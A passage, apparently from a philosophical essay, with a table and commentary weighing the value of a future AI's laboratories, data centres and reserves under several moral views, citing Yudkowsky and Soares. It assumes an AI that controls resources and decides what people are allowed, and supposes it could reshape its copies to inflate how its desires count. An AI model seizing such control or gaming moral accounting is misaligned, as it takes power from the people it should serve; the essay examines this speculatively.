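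| What matters | Laboratories | Data centres | Stored resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and suffering | Only what conscious researchers feel | Possibly almost everything, good or bad | Nothing until they support a conscious mind |
| Satisfied desires | Every discovery the AI wanted | Every computer it wanted, and the wishes of any minds inside | Every reserve it wanted for its own sake |
| Knowledge for its own sake | A great deal, even if nobody enjoys it | Whatever new things they work out | Nothing |
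| Full lives, with discovery, variety and care for others | Part of a good life, if someone is living it | A great deal, if the minds inside care about one another | Useful only for supporting such lives |
| People alive today | Cures and inventions that reach them | A home for those who choose to live as software | Whatever the AI lets them have |

The view that satisfied desires matter is the most favorable to this AI, but it is unclear how to count the AI's desires. If the whole system is one agent, a solar system full of laboratories may satisfy only one desire, and it is hard to say how many human desires that should outweigh. If the system is a trillion copies that each want to do research, the same laboratories satisfy a trillion desires. The AI could switch from one description to the other by changing how its copies share memories, even if the laboratories stayed the same.

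For someone who cares about pleasure and suffering, the data centres matter most and are the hardest part to judge. Two of them could use the same power and produce the same discoveries even if one ran minds that loved their work and the other ran programs that felt nothing. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about which features last, which kind the AI ran would depend on exactly what it had come to want. It would have a reason to keep conscious researchers if it valued the experience of finding things out, but if it wanted only the findings, it would replace them as soon as it had something faster.
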